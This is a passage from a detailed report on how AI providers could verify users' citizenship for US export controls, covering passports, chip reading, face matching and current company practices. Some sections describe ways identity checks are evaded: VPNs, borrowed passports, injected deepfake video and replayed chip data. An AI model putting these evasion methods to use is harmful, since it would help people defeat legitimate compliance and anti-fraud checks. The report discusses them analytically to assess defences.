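Companies face the same problem with their own employees, who may have access to source code, chip designs or model weights that customers never see. They usually handle it with a technology control plan, a written document that explains how the organisation keeps controlled technology from people not authorised to have it. The plan normally lists the technology, its location, who may use it and under which licence. It also describes the locks, passwords and network permissions that keep others out, covers training, and names someone to check that the plan works. BIS commonly expects to see one when a company applies for a deemed export licence for an employee.

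An employer has better information than an online service because it has met the employee and controls the building and the network. When a US company petitions for a foreign worker on an H-1B, L-1 or O-1A visa, it must also certify on the immigration form whether it needs an export licence to release technology to that person. It should therefore have worked out the licence status of many foreign employees before they start, although anti-discrimination law restricts how it can ask other staff about citizenship.

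That certification reflects the job as the employer described it at the time. If an engineer later moves from a billing software team to one that handles model weights, someone should check the new technology against her status before her access changes. The controlled technology can change too, as it did for Anthropic's foreign employees on 12 June. If a plan had covered only weights and source code, managers could not have used it to determine whose access to the running models to cut off.

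## Can an online service prove what citizenship a person holds?

An online service can get strong proof of US citizenship from someone who has a US passport and a phone that can read its chip. About half of Americans have no passport, so this method doesn't work for everyone. Proving that someone is not a US citizen is harder still, because a person who shows a French passport may also have an American one.

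The EAR rules depend on whether someone is a foreign person, not just on their citizenship, so a service with accurate citizenship records for everyone would still misclassify green-card holders and refugees.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Citizenship, and the real location of anyone using a VPN |
| Payment card | The issuing bank's country, often a billing address | Citizenship, and whether the user is the cardholder |
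| Phone number | The country that the number belongs to | Citizenship and current location |
| Self-declaration | Anything the service asks, including green cards and the order of citizenships | Whether the answer is true |
| US driving licence | Name, date of birth, face and address | Citizenship, on an ordinary licence |
| Passport scan | Identity, face and one nationality | Whether the passport is genuine, other nationalities, a green card |
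| Passport chip | The same facts, with the issuing country's digital signature | Other nationalities, a green card |
| National digital identity | Identity and sometimes nationality, with a government's confirmation | Everyone whose country has no such scheme |
| Government database | Official status, often up to date | Anyone the database leaves out |

The last two rows are of little use for Americans. The United States has no national digital identity and no central register of citizens, since the states keep the birth records. Federal systems for checking immigration status serve government agencies and employers, and a company generally can't use them to screen its customers. Some other countries, such as Japan, have good digital identities but also issue them to foreign residents, so a service must read the nationality field to tell who is a citizen.

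Self-declaration is the weakest evidence in the table but also the most flexible. A service can use a form to ask dual citizens when they acquired each citizenship, which may be decisive under the EAR and which no passport shows. It could therefore rely on declarations for personal history and use documents to check the parts that matter most.

### Why location and residence are not enough

A service locates a user by looking up their IP address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. This usually gives the right country for people who aren't hiding their location. A virtual private network (VPN) passes the connection through another server, so a user in Shanghai can appear to be in Los Angeles. Honest users can also appear in the wrong place, for example when an employer routes all its staff's traffic through one office.

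A service can compare the IP address with the phone number, the card's billing address and, if the user agrees, the phone's GPS location. If they all match, the location is more credible, but inferring citizenship from it would still give the wrong answer for a French student in Boston or an American who has lived in Paris for ten years.

Proof of residence has the same limit, because people can live, work, rent flats and hold bank accounts in a country for years without becoming citizens or permanent residents.

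### Driving licences and foreign passports

An ordinary US driving licence does not prove citizenship. States issue licences to residents, including foreign students and workers, and some states do not check immigration status for one class of licence. A few northern states sell an "enhanced" licence only to citizens. *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, counts four documents as proof of citizenship: a US birth certificate, a US passport, a naturalization certificate and a certificate of citizenship. An identity check that accepts either a passport or a driving licence will therefore verify many people without revealing their citizenship. Anthropic's check accepts either, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

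An ordinary driving licence can still help with the EAR's test. Under the federal REAL ID Act, a state that gives a compliant licence to someone on a temporary visa must mark it as temporary. A compliant licence without that mark suggests that the holder was not a foreign person when the state issued it. This evidence is indirect, and it goes out of date if the holder later gives up a green card.

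A foreign passport shows that one country regards the holder as its citizen, but that country has no reason to record the holder's status elsewhere. The two Chinese engineers in California, one with a green card and one on a work visa, would upload passports that look the same. A woman with Irish and American citizenship could upload her Irish passport and appear to be a foreign person. A passport's issue date doesn't help with the EAR's rule about the most recent status either, because someone who became Canadian in 1994 might hold a Canadian passport issued in 2024.

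A valid US passport, by contrast, shows that the holder is not a foreign person, whatever other passports they have. So a service that asks everyone to upload "a passport" will collect many that don't establish whether the user is a foreign person. It would do better to ask whether the user has a document that rules this out, such as a US passport, a green card or a refugee travel document.

### Reading a passport chip

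Modern passports contain a chip that a phone can read at close range. *Crossing Borders* and two later papers describe the main steps, which go roughly like this:

1. The phone's camera reads the machine-readable zone, two lines of characters on the photo page.
2. The phone derives a key from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date, and uses it to answer a random challenge from the chip. As *Crossing Borders* (2008) explains, this prevents strangers from reading a passport without the holder's knowledge. Newer passports use a stronger method for the same purpose.
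3. The chip sends its files over an encrypted connection. One file contains the name, nationality, date of birth and passport number, and another contains the photograph.
4. The software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It compares these hashes with the ones in the chip's "security object", which the issuing country has signed.
5. The software checks that signature with a certificate stored on the passport, and then checks the certificate against the country's root certificate. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019), countries issue a new signing certificate every three months and publish the certificates online.
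6. If the chip supports it, the software sends another random challenge, which the chip can answer only with a private key that never leaves it.

Steps 4 and 5 detect tampering. If a forger changes the nationality from CHN to USA, the hash no longer matches, and making a new signature would require the US government's private key. But a perfect copy of a genuine passport's files still has a valid signature, so step 6 is needed to detect copies. *A Survey of System Security in Contactless Electronic Passports* (2010) describes a stronger version of step 6 called chip authentication, which also sets up fresh encryption keys for each session, and rates it the strongest method then known.

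Step 6 matters more online than at a border, where an officer holds the passport. An online service receives only data from a phone that the user controls, so somebody who once copied the files from an American's passport could send them repeatedly. The service can verify that the original chip is present if its own server issues the challenge, but not every passport supports this.

A passport's digital signature is also made on the day of issue and not updated afterwards. US adult passports last ten years, and the signature stays valid even if the passport is stolen or revoked in that time. To catch these passports, the service needs a separate list of them, which it may not have access to.

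### Matching a selfie to the passport

The chip does not show who is holding the phone. Some digital credentials require a PIN, but ordinary electronic passports do not, so the service usually compares the user's face with the photograph. The user takes a selfie or a short video, and software checks that it shows a live person instead of a printed photo, a screen or a mask. An algorithm then turns both faces into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. The service accepts the match if the similarity score is above a threshold.

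Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the software accepts an impostor, but increases false non-matches, where it rejects the real owner. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. It also requires liveness checks to let through fewer than 7% of impostor attacks. The guidelines come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, and are voluntary for private companies.

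In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 systems that match selfies to identity documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Three failed to match more than half of the pairs that showed the same person. When the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven systems performed acceptably.

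The figure for similar impostors is the relevant one for export controls, because someone who wants to borrow a US passport will not pick a random American and may have a cousin who holds one. Good systems still perform well against similar impostors. Shufti, one of the vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%. A sibling who looks very much like the owner could be much harder to catch than these figures suggest.

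### NIST's identity assurance levels

NIST's guidelines define three levels of identity proofing:

- At level 1, the service collects one piece of evidence, checks the person's details against a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. Comparing faces is optional.
- At level 2, it needs stronger evidence, such as one electronic passport, two driving licences or similar documents, or one of these plus a bank or phone account. It must also check more rigorously that the applicant owns them.
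- At level 3, a trained agent deals with the applicant at a physical site, either in the same room or through a kiosk, and the service collects a biometric such as a face image.

The core facts that Temoshok and colleagues tell services to collect are a person's name, date of birth, address and a government identifier, such as a passport or driving licence number. Citizenship is not on the list. A service may add it, but someone can pass even level 3 without anyone establishing their citizenship. Advertising "level 2 verification" is therefore not evidence that a company can comply with a nationality rule.

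NIST also grades evidence by how well it supports identity. It rates bank and phone accounts "fair", physical driving licences "strong", and electronic passports "superior" if the service checks the digital signature. Digital driving licences on a phone are also "superior", although they are no better than plastic ones at proving citizenship. A birth certificate can prove citizenship but has no photograph to compare with a selfie, and NIST does not include it among its examples. The US passport is the only common document that works well as proof of both identity and citizenship.

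### How often remote checks go wrong

The most useful test of a complete remote identity check comes from the General Services Administration, which runs many of the US government's shared services. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial services between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants photographed their identity cards and faces on their own phones, so the lighting and cameras varied as they would in real use.

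Four services wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One service rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The study counted a failure at any stage, including a blurred photo, and left out people who gave up partway. A real service would let people try again, which should lower the final rejection rate. Since every participant was genuine, the study didn't measure how many impostors would get through.

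In the 2025 DHS document test, which used genuine and fake state identity documents, only two of seven systems kept false acceptances within the threshold. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

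Microblink's system performed best. *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, by the company's chief executive, Thompson, reports that it rejected 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of fakes. Its lead over the other systems is large enough that the choice of vendor could matter more than the choice of assurance level.

NIST's limit for automated document checks is 10% for each kind of error, so a system could meet it and still accept one fake in ten. According to Biometric Update, the limit came from an earlier DHS test of 12 systems, in which results varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the document. The limit doesn't apply to checks of a chip's digital signature, which don't involve comparable uncertainty. None of these tests measured how well a service determines citizenship.

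### AI-made forgeries

Image generators can produce a convincing picture of a passport, or a video of a face that turns and blinks on request. An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds a forged image or video directly into the identity check as though the phone had just recorded it. Temoshok and colleagues write that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to such attacks in some way, including live video calls with a trained agent.

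The guidelines require services to look for virtual cameras and tampered phones, and to analyse images for signs of forgery. On video calls, the agent must also ask the person to do something unpredictable, such as move an object in front of their face. According to the guidelines, live capture and liveness checks still can't stop every attack of this kind.

Fake documents seem harder to spot than fake faces. In DHS's liveness test, the best of 18 systems let no fakes through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. That test used fakes held up to a camera, so a perfect score doesn't show that the system would stop an injected video. In a 2025 competition on detecting spoofed identity cards, Biometric Update reports, the winners of the two tracks had error rates of 6.36% and 11.34% at the setting where a system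 wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Image generators have improved much since these tests, so the figures may now be too optimistic.

A service that requires the passport's chip does not need to judge whether a picture looks real, because an AI model can draw a US passport but can't produce the US government's signature on the chip's data. The face check is still vulnerable. An attacker who has a stolen passport could read its chip, take the photograph from it and generate a video of the owner.

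### Proving citizenship without showing the passport

A passport chip reveals far more than an export-control check needs. A zero-knowledge proof could reveal only that the holder is a US citizen. According to *Leveraging Self-Sovereign Identity, Blockchain, and Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2022), an honest person who follows the procedure for such a proof must almost always succeed, and a dishonest one must have only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of something false. The proof must also reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

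In the formal version in *bpK#* (2026), the user's software takes a public statement *x* and private data *w*, and computes a short proof *π*. The service runs a verification program on *x* and *π* and gets 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. It never sees *w*. For a passport, the parts might be:

```
public (x)    the US root certificate, today's date and
              a random number from the service
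private (w)   the passport's files, its signed security object and
              the certificate that signed it

the proof shows that
  the root certificate verifies the signing certificate, and
  the signing certificate verifies the security object, and
  the security object contains the hash of the nationality file, and
  that file gives the nationality as USA, and
  the passport has not expired
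```

These are the checks from steps 4 and 5 above, plus two conditions, carried out on the user's phone. The random number stops anyone from reusing a recorded proof. In 2019, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* proposed a similar use of electronic identity documents to let people join a blockchain anonymously but only once.

The proof shows that somebody had the data from a valid US passport, but not that this person is the user. The phone could compare a selfie with the chip's photograph before making the proof, but then the service has to trust software on a device that the user controls. If the service does the comparison itself, it has to receive both images, which loses much of the privacy.

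A citizen could also make proofs for thousands of strangers. A service could prevent this by requiring a pseudonym, a code that the software calculates from the passport and the name of the service. Other services would receive different codes, but the same passport would always produce the same code for that service, so the citizen could open only one account there with it. The citizen could still lend that account to someone else.

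For the EAR, "not a foreign person" would be a better statement to prove than "US citizen", because a green-card holder could not prove the latter. The user could prove it with either a passport or a digital green card, which NIST already lists as superior evidence, without revealing which one they have. The service could keep the proof as its record for five years without holding any passport data that someone could steal. It is unclear whether BIS would accept a record that does not name the user.

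### How many Americans have the documents

The share of Americans with a passport rose from 5% in 1990 to 48% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026). It is probably a little higher now. USAFacts' *How many US passports are issued each year?* counts 183.2 million valid passports in fiscal year 2025. *How Many Americans Have a Passport in 2026?*, by the travel company Rustic Pathways, gives the State Department's figure for 2026 as 190.5 million. Both totals include passport cards, and many people have both a card and a book, so there are fewer holders than passports. Rustic Pathways estimates that 48% to 53% of the population holds a passport.

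More people can prove their citizenship if birth certificates count. A 2023 survey found that 9.1% of voting-age citizens, or 21.3 million people, lacked ready access to any proof of citizenship (Brennan Center for Justice, 2024). Of these, 3.8 million had no such document at all. The survey defined ready access as being able to get the document by the next day. Most purposes allow more time than that, but an order that takes effect immediately, like the letter to Anthropic, allows less.

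The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to have proof of citizenship but had the most trouble accessing it, perhaps because their birth certificates were at their parents' homes. This could matter for an AI service with many young users.

### One million applicants

Suppose that one million people, 40,000 of them foreign persons, apply to use a controlled AI model. Suppose also that the service's check catches 98% of the foreign persons, and that 9% of the other 960,000 applicants lack the documents it requires. All of these numbers are assumptions except the 9%, which is close to the survey's figure. The service would wrongly admit 800 foreign persons and refuse 86,400 eligible people, or 108 for each foreign person admitted.

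This overestimates the service's performance, because it assumes that everyone with documents passes the check. The next table uses published rates instead. It treats all 960,000 eligible applicants as citizens, since the surveys cover only citizens. It also assumes that the remote check wrongly rejects 10.5% of people with documents, the best result in the General Services Administration's test.

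| What the service accepts | Share without it | Refused for lack of documents | Rejected by the remote check | Total refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any proof of citizenship, by the next day | 9.1% | 87,400 | 91,600 | 179,000 |
| Any proof of citizenship, with time to find it | 1.6% | 15,600 | 99,200 | 114,800 |
| A US passport only | 52% | 499,200 | 48,400 | 547,600 |

The 1.6% in the second row is the share of voting-age citizens who have no document at all, about 3.8 million people. Under the options in the first two rows, someone with only a birth certificate would also have to show a photo identity card. Nobody appears to have tested how well remote checks detect a fake birth certificate, so these options refuse fewer people but are less secure by an unknown amount. The option in the third row is the most secure, but it would refuse more than half of eligible applicants,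 although people who pay for AI models may well be more likely than average to have a passport.

The 98% is harder to replace, because no published test measures how many foreign persons a citizenship check catches. Most of them would presumably admit that they are foreign or show their own passports, and would be refused. Only those who cheat successfully would get in. If all 40,000 submitted forged documents, the best system in the DHS test would accept about 350 and the one with the 13.8% error rate about 5,500. If only one in a hundred tried, they would accept about 4 and 55. The share of people who try to cheat therefore affects the result more than the quality of the check does, and the provider can't know that share in advance.

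The service can still verify many of the people its software rejects by having staff review their cases. NIST recommends trained reviewers ("trusted referees") for applicants who fail the automated checks or lack the usual documents. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 91,600 rejected applicants in the first row, again an assumption, the reviews would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years for one full-time employee. At the same rates, Anthropic would have needed dozens of years of full-time work for every ten million people it checked.

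## What do AI and cloud companies check today?

AI companies mostly check where their customers are, and ask only some for an identity document. Anthropic and OpenAI also verify some businesses, and Anthropic refuses companies whose majority owners are in countries such as China. Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship, although some Russian users suspect that the company suspended them because of their passports. Access to cloud regions built for the US government depends on citizenship or permanent residence, and customers there usually vouch for their own staff.

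### Lists of supported countries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of countries where people may use their models. Anthropic's list leaves out Russia, China and Hong Kong. Developers who call OpenAI's or Google's models from an unlisted country normally get an error message about their location. These lists are terms of business and are often stricter than export-control law. For example, the EAR do not generally stop a US company from answering a cooking question from Hong Kong.

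To enforce a list, a company has to know where its users actually are. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), users in Russia began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October. One had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a virtual server in Helsinki. His IP address would have placed him in Finland, so Anthropic probably had other evidence or recognised that the address belonged to a hosting company. Users in Hong Kong who connected through VPNs also lost access.

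After an earlier round of blocks in May, a Russian consultant suggested that Anthropic's systems might react to accounts whose IP address and region keep changing. If he is right, frequent travellers could look suspicious too.

Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its own figures, as reported by The Moscow Times. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts, about 11% of the number of appeals. The figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how often Anthropic gets someone's location wrong.

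### Companies with owners in unsupported countries

A Chinese company can get around a list of countries by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this in September 2025 by barring companies controlled by unsupported jurisdictions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. It also feared that they would use distillation to improve their own models.

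Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the block the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The claim can only be true of limits based on ownership, because Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in China itself.

Anthropic's test resembles BIS's headquarters test, but the two can produce different results. For example, two unrelated Shenzhen companies might each own 30% of a Singapore start-up, while its founders in Singapore own the rest. Anthropic's test appears to bar the start-up because companies headquartered in China own 60% of it. BIS's test may not cover the start-up because neither Shenzhen company is obviously its ultimate parent.

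In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described this as a tightening of the rules, though it added that Anthropic called it a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the policy page that took effect on 12 November with the version from May and found no difference. As Meduza summarises them, the rules bar

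- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees anywhere
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake.

Kommersant adds that the rules on companies apply regardless of their employees' citizenship. A French engineer in Paris who works for a Moscow company therefore can't use Claude, while a Russian engineer in Paris who works for a French company can, at least under the written rules.

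Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not explain how the company finds out who owns a customer. Its business verification asks for a registration number, which leads to an entry in a public register. Some registers name shareholders, but Delaware's does not name owners. Learning where an individual subscriber works is even harder, because someone who pays with a personal card has no reason to mention an employer.

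### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, about two months before the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals, so the checks were not a response to it. They also did not help Anthropic comply, since few users had gone through them and many accepted documents do not show citizenship.

Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says the company may verify users' identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, and as part of other safety and compliance measures. The last category could cover export controls, but the page does not mention them. A spokesperson gave a narrower description, limiting the checks to "a small number of cases" where activity suggested fraud or abuse, in a statement that Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) repeats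 from Business Insider. Some early coverage made the checks sound universal, such as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, which reported that users would soon need government ID to use the service.

A company called Persona Identities carries out the check. An individual needs a physical, unexpired photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital IDs, including digital driving licences.

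Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images. If Anthropic relied on these checks to comply with the EAR, it would have to make sure Persona kept the evidence for the required five years.

The company's age checks reveal much less. As Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains, another provider, Yoti, checks that a user is at least 18 and then deletes the images. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A provider could report a citizenship check the same way.

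### Suspensions after showing a Russian passport

In late October 2026, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had suspended them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One wrote that he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work and personal projects. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), he lost his account immediately after uploading his passport, two days after Anthropic had charged him for his subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

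A user in Georgia published a letter that appears to come from Anthropic's security team. It cited "a large number of signals" on his account that violated the usage policy and said staff had reviewed them, but did not name a violation. Another user said that he could export his old chats but not send new messages, and that his appeal had failed.

Several people reported losing access after showing Russian documents, but nobody has confirmed the reason. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on 29 October. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions, and had no confirmation that the letter was genuine.

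The timing is the best evidence that the passports mattered, because Anthropic had little reason to ask for these users' documents first if it had already decided to ban them for something else. The company may also treat a Russian passport as a sign that someone lives in Russia. That would fit Meduza's report that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. The man in New Zealand had a visa but not permanent residence, and a passport check alone would not have shown his visa.

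But Anthropic does not choose users for these checks at random. If it mainly checks accounts that already look suspicious, many will lose access whatever passport their owners show. A Russian citizen abroad may have opened his account while in Russia, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Others may work remotely for a Russian company, which would bar them under the written rules. People who pass a check are also less likely to post about it.

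EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some Chinese users kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports, which does not fit a simple ban on passports from unsupported countries. One said he passed a check on 31 October but lost his account after a second review on 12 November. These reports also come from users' own posts, so they are no more reliable than the Russian ones.

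Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many people it checked and suspended, broken down by the country that issued their documents and the country where they live. If Russian passport holders in supported countries had a much higher suspension rate than other residents with similar warning signs, that would be strong evidence that nationality mattered. As of 12 November, the company had not published even the total number of checks.

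### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" process in April 2025, a year before Anthropic's checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the process gave developers access to advanced models and additional features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and a product may require either or both.

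OpenAI's business check compares an organisation's name, address and official identifiers with company or tax records. It may also screen for compliance risks, and OpenAI can ask how the customer intends to use its services. The identity check requires a physical ID from one of OpenAI's supported countries and territories, and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

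The rule on where the ID comes from is close to a nationality test, but its effect depends on which document someone has. A Russian citizen in California could use a Californian driving licence, while one who had just arrived in New Zealand might have only a Russian passport. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked whether the company accepts Russian IDs. Another user replied that Persona, which he named as OpenAI's provider, has a category for Russian internal passports. This suggests that Persona can read the document, but not that OpenAI accepts it.

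OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards. A green card would show that its holder is not a foreign person under the EAR, but an employment authorisation card would not show whether its holder is one, since foreign students, who are foreign persons, and refugees, who are not, can both have one.

Developers who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had, a milder consequence than Claude's Russian users reportedly faced, but nobody can manually override the result. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and makes no exceptions.

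Google and Microsoft normally ask new cloud customers for a payment card, and Microsoft also asks for a phone number. These details give only a rough idea of the customer's country. Microsoft has required a separate application for some sensitive features, such as turning off content filters on OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. The application lets Microsoft review the organisation and its planned use before giving access.

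### Promises about licences

Companies usually deal with licence status in their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to give access to people or countries, or for uses, where US or other applicable law prohibits it, including access without a required licence. Customers must also help Anthropic verify their identity and use of the service on reasonable request. Anthropic can suspend or end the service immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits supplying the customer.

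Such a promise gives Anthropic a reason to cut off a customer that breaks it, and some evidence that Anthropic acted in good faith. But Anthropic cannot learn from it whether a particular user needs a licence. The promise also doesn't remove Anthropic's own duty to get one, as the June 2026 order showed.

### Cloud regions for US persons

Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government are separate clouds for US agencies, defence contractors and others with sensitive data. For these services, "US person" means anyone who is not a foreign person. This definition is narrower than the one in section 744.6 of the EAR, so the French student in Boston would not qualify.

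To open an account on Amazon's GovCloud, a customer must be a US organisation, and the person responsible for the account must confirm that they are a US person. Amazon uses US citizens to run the GovCloud regions. The customer then creates logins for its own employees and decides which of them may see controlled data. If the customer gives a login to an engineer from abroad, it may violate ITAR, and Amazon may never notice.

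Microsoft checks that an organisation is eligible before selling it Azure Government, and limits potential access to customer data to staff who are screened US persons. Google's ordinary cloud has a setting that places similar limits on support staff. Until July 2025, Microsoft used engineers in China, supervised by Americans with security clearances, to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Microsoft ended the practice after it became public.

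This system works for a small contracted customer base because each customer already knows its staff. A defence contractor often has to establish which of its engineers are US persons to comply with ITAR anyway, and it could lose government work if it wrongly vouches for someone. The cloud company only has to investigate the organisation, and it has a contact there if anything looks wrong.

Anthropic's government service seems to follow the same approach. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub-processors*, Palantir handles all data for Claude for Government users, and none of it goes to Persona. An agency that buys access presumably decides which of its employees may log in.

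### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, the day Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that the companies got access through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, and officials were mainly worried about the models' cyber capabilities.

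Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. But The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing this strict. The memo is probably the better guide to how the preview worked, since Altman was telling his own staff what to expect.

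OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) describes the release as federally approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given clearance, saying OpenAI did not need permission. Both accounts could be true in a sense, if OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but did not want to release the models against the government's wishes.

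None of these reports mentions a test of users' citizenship. Officials could consider 20 companies one at a time, and OpenAI could let each company control its own logins. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

### Which facts each service checks

The table covers the checks that companies or press reports describe. Companies may carry out others that they keep private.

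| Service | Fact | When | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Location | At sign-up and during use | Probably IP addresses and other account data |
| Claude | Citizenship | No stated rule, but an ID check can reveal it | Passport or national identity card |
| Claude, for organisations | Headquarters and ownership | When Anthropic asks for business verification | Legal name, address and registration number |
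| Claude, for organisations | Licence status | On accepting the terms | The customer's promise |
| OpenAI | Location | During use | Probably IP addresses |
| OpenAI | Citizenship, indirectly | Before access to some models and features | Country that issued the ID |
| OpenAI, for organisations | Registered or operating address | Before access to some products | Company or tax records and official documents |
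| Google's Gemini models, for developers | Location | During use | Probably IP addresses |
| Microsoft Azure | Location, roughly | At sign-up | Phone number and payment card |
| Amazon GovCloud | Citizenship or permanent residence | At sign-up for the account's owner, later for other users | The owner's confirmation, then the customer's own checks |
| Azure Government | The organisation's eligibility | Before purchase | Information from the organisation |
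| GPT-5.6 preview | None of the four, as far as reported | Before access | Government approval of each company |

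## How far can a company see beyond the account holder?

An AI company can know who opened an account but nothing about the person using it. The account holder may be a software firm that has built the model into a product, and that firm's customers may be employers with thousands of staff. SAP and Microsoft have both paid penalties to the US government after their software reached end users through such intermediaries.

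### One request and six parties

Suppose a US developer offers its model through a cloud company's marketplace, where businesses can rent other companies' software. A vendor in Denver builds a contract-review tool that uses the model, and an insurer in Chicago buys the tool. One of the insurer's employees, an Indian citizen on a work visa, sets up an agent (a program that uses the model to carry out tasks by itself) to check new contracts every night.

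The agent sends a contract to the vendor's tool, which adds its own instructions and forwards everything to the marketplace under the vendor's account. If the cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the model's developer may never see the request. If the developer does see it, the request appears to come from the vendor, an American software company.

Under an order like the one of June 2026, the request would need a licence because the employee is a foreign person, even if the developer's record of that company had the correct address and owners and showed no match on any restricted-party list.

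| Party | Information it usually has | Information it usually lacks | What it could pass on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Which model ran and whether it needs a licence | The vendor's clients and their staff | Notice that a model is controlled, and terms that others must accept |
| Cloud marketplace | The vendor's name, payments and volume of use | The vendor's clients | The vendor's identity and country |
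| Software vendor | The insurer's name and a login for each user | Users' citizenship | The insurer's name and a code for each user |
| Insurer | The employee's job, workplace and immigration status | Which model the tool calls | Confirmation of her status |
| Employee | Her citizenships and when she acquired them | Which model the tool calls | A declaration |
| Agent | Its instructions and the login it runs under | Anything about the people behind that login | A record of who set it up |

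The developer knows which model is controlled and the insurer knows who is using it, but they may have no contract with each other. Greenberg Traurig warns that some integrations automatically adopt a developer's latest model. The insurer's staff could therefore start using a controlled model without anyone at the insurer choosing it. The firm advises companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, and find out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

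### Contracts and tokens

Companies usually handle such a chain by contract. The developer makes the cloud company promise to keep out unauthorised users, the cloud company gets the same promise from the vendor, and so on down to the insurer. As with Anthropic's commercial terms, the developer learns nothing about particular users from these promises. It also cannot tell if the vendor forgot to include the clause in one of its thousands of contracts.

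A technical token could carry the missing fact with the request. Many employers already use signed tokens to let staff log in to outside software with their work account. For export control, the token might contain this:

```
signed by         the insurer
employee          4471
foreign person    yes
EAR country       India
agent             overnight contract check
valid             for this request only, until 02:15
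```

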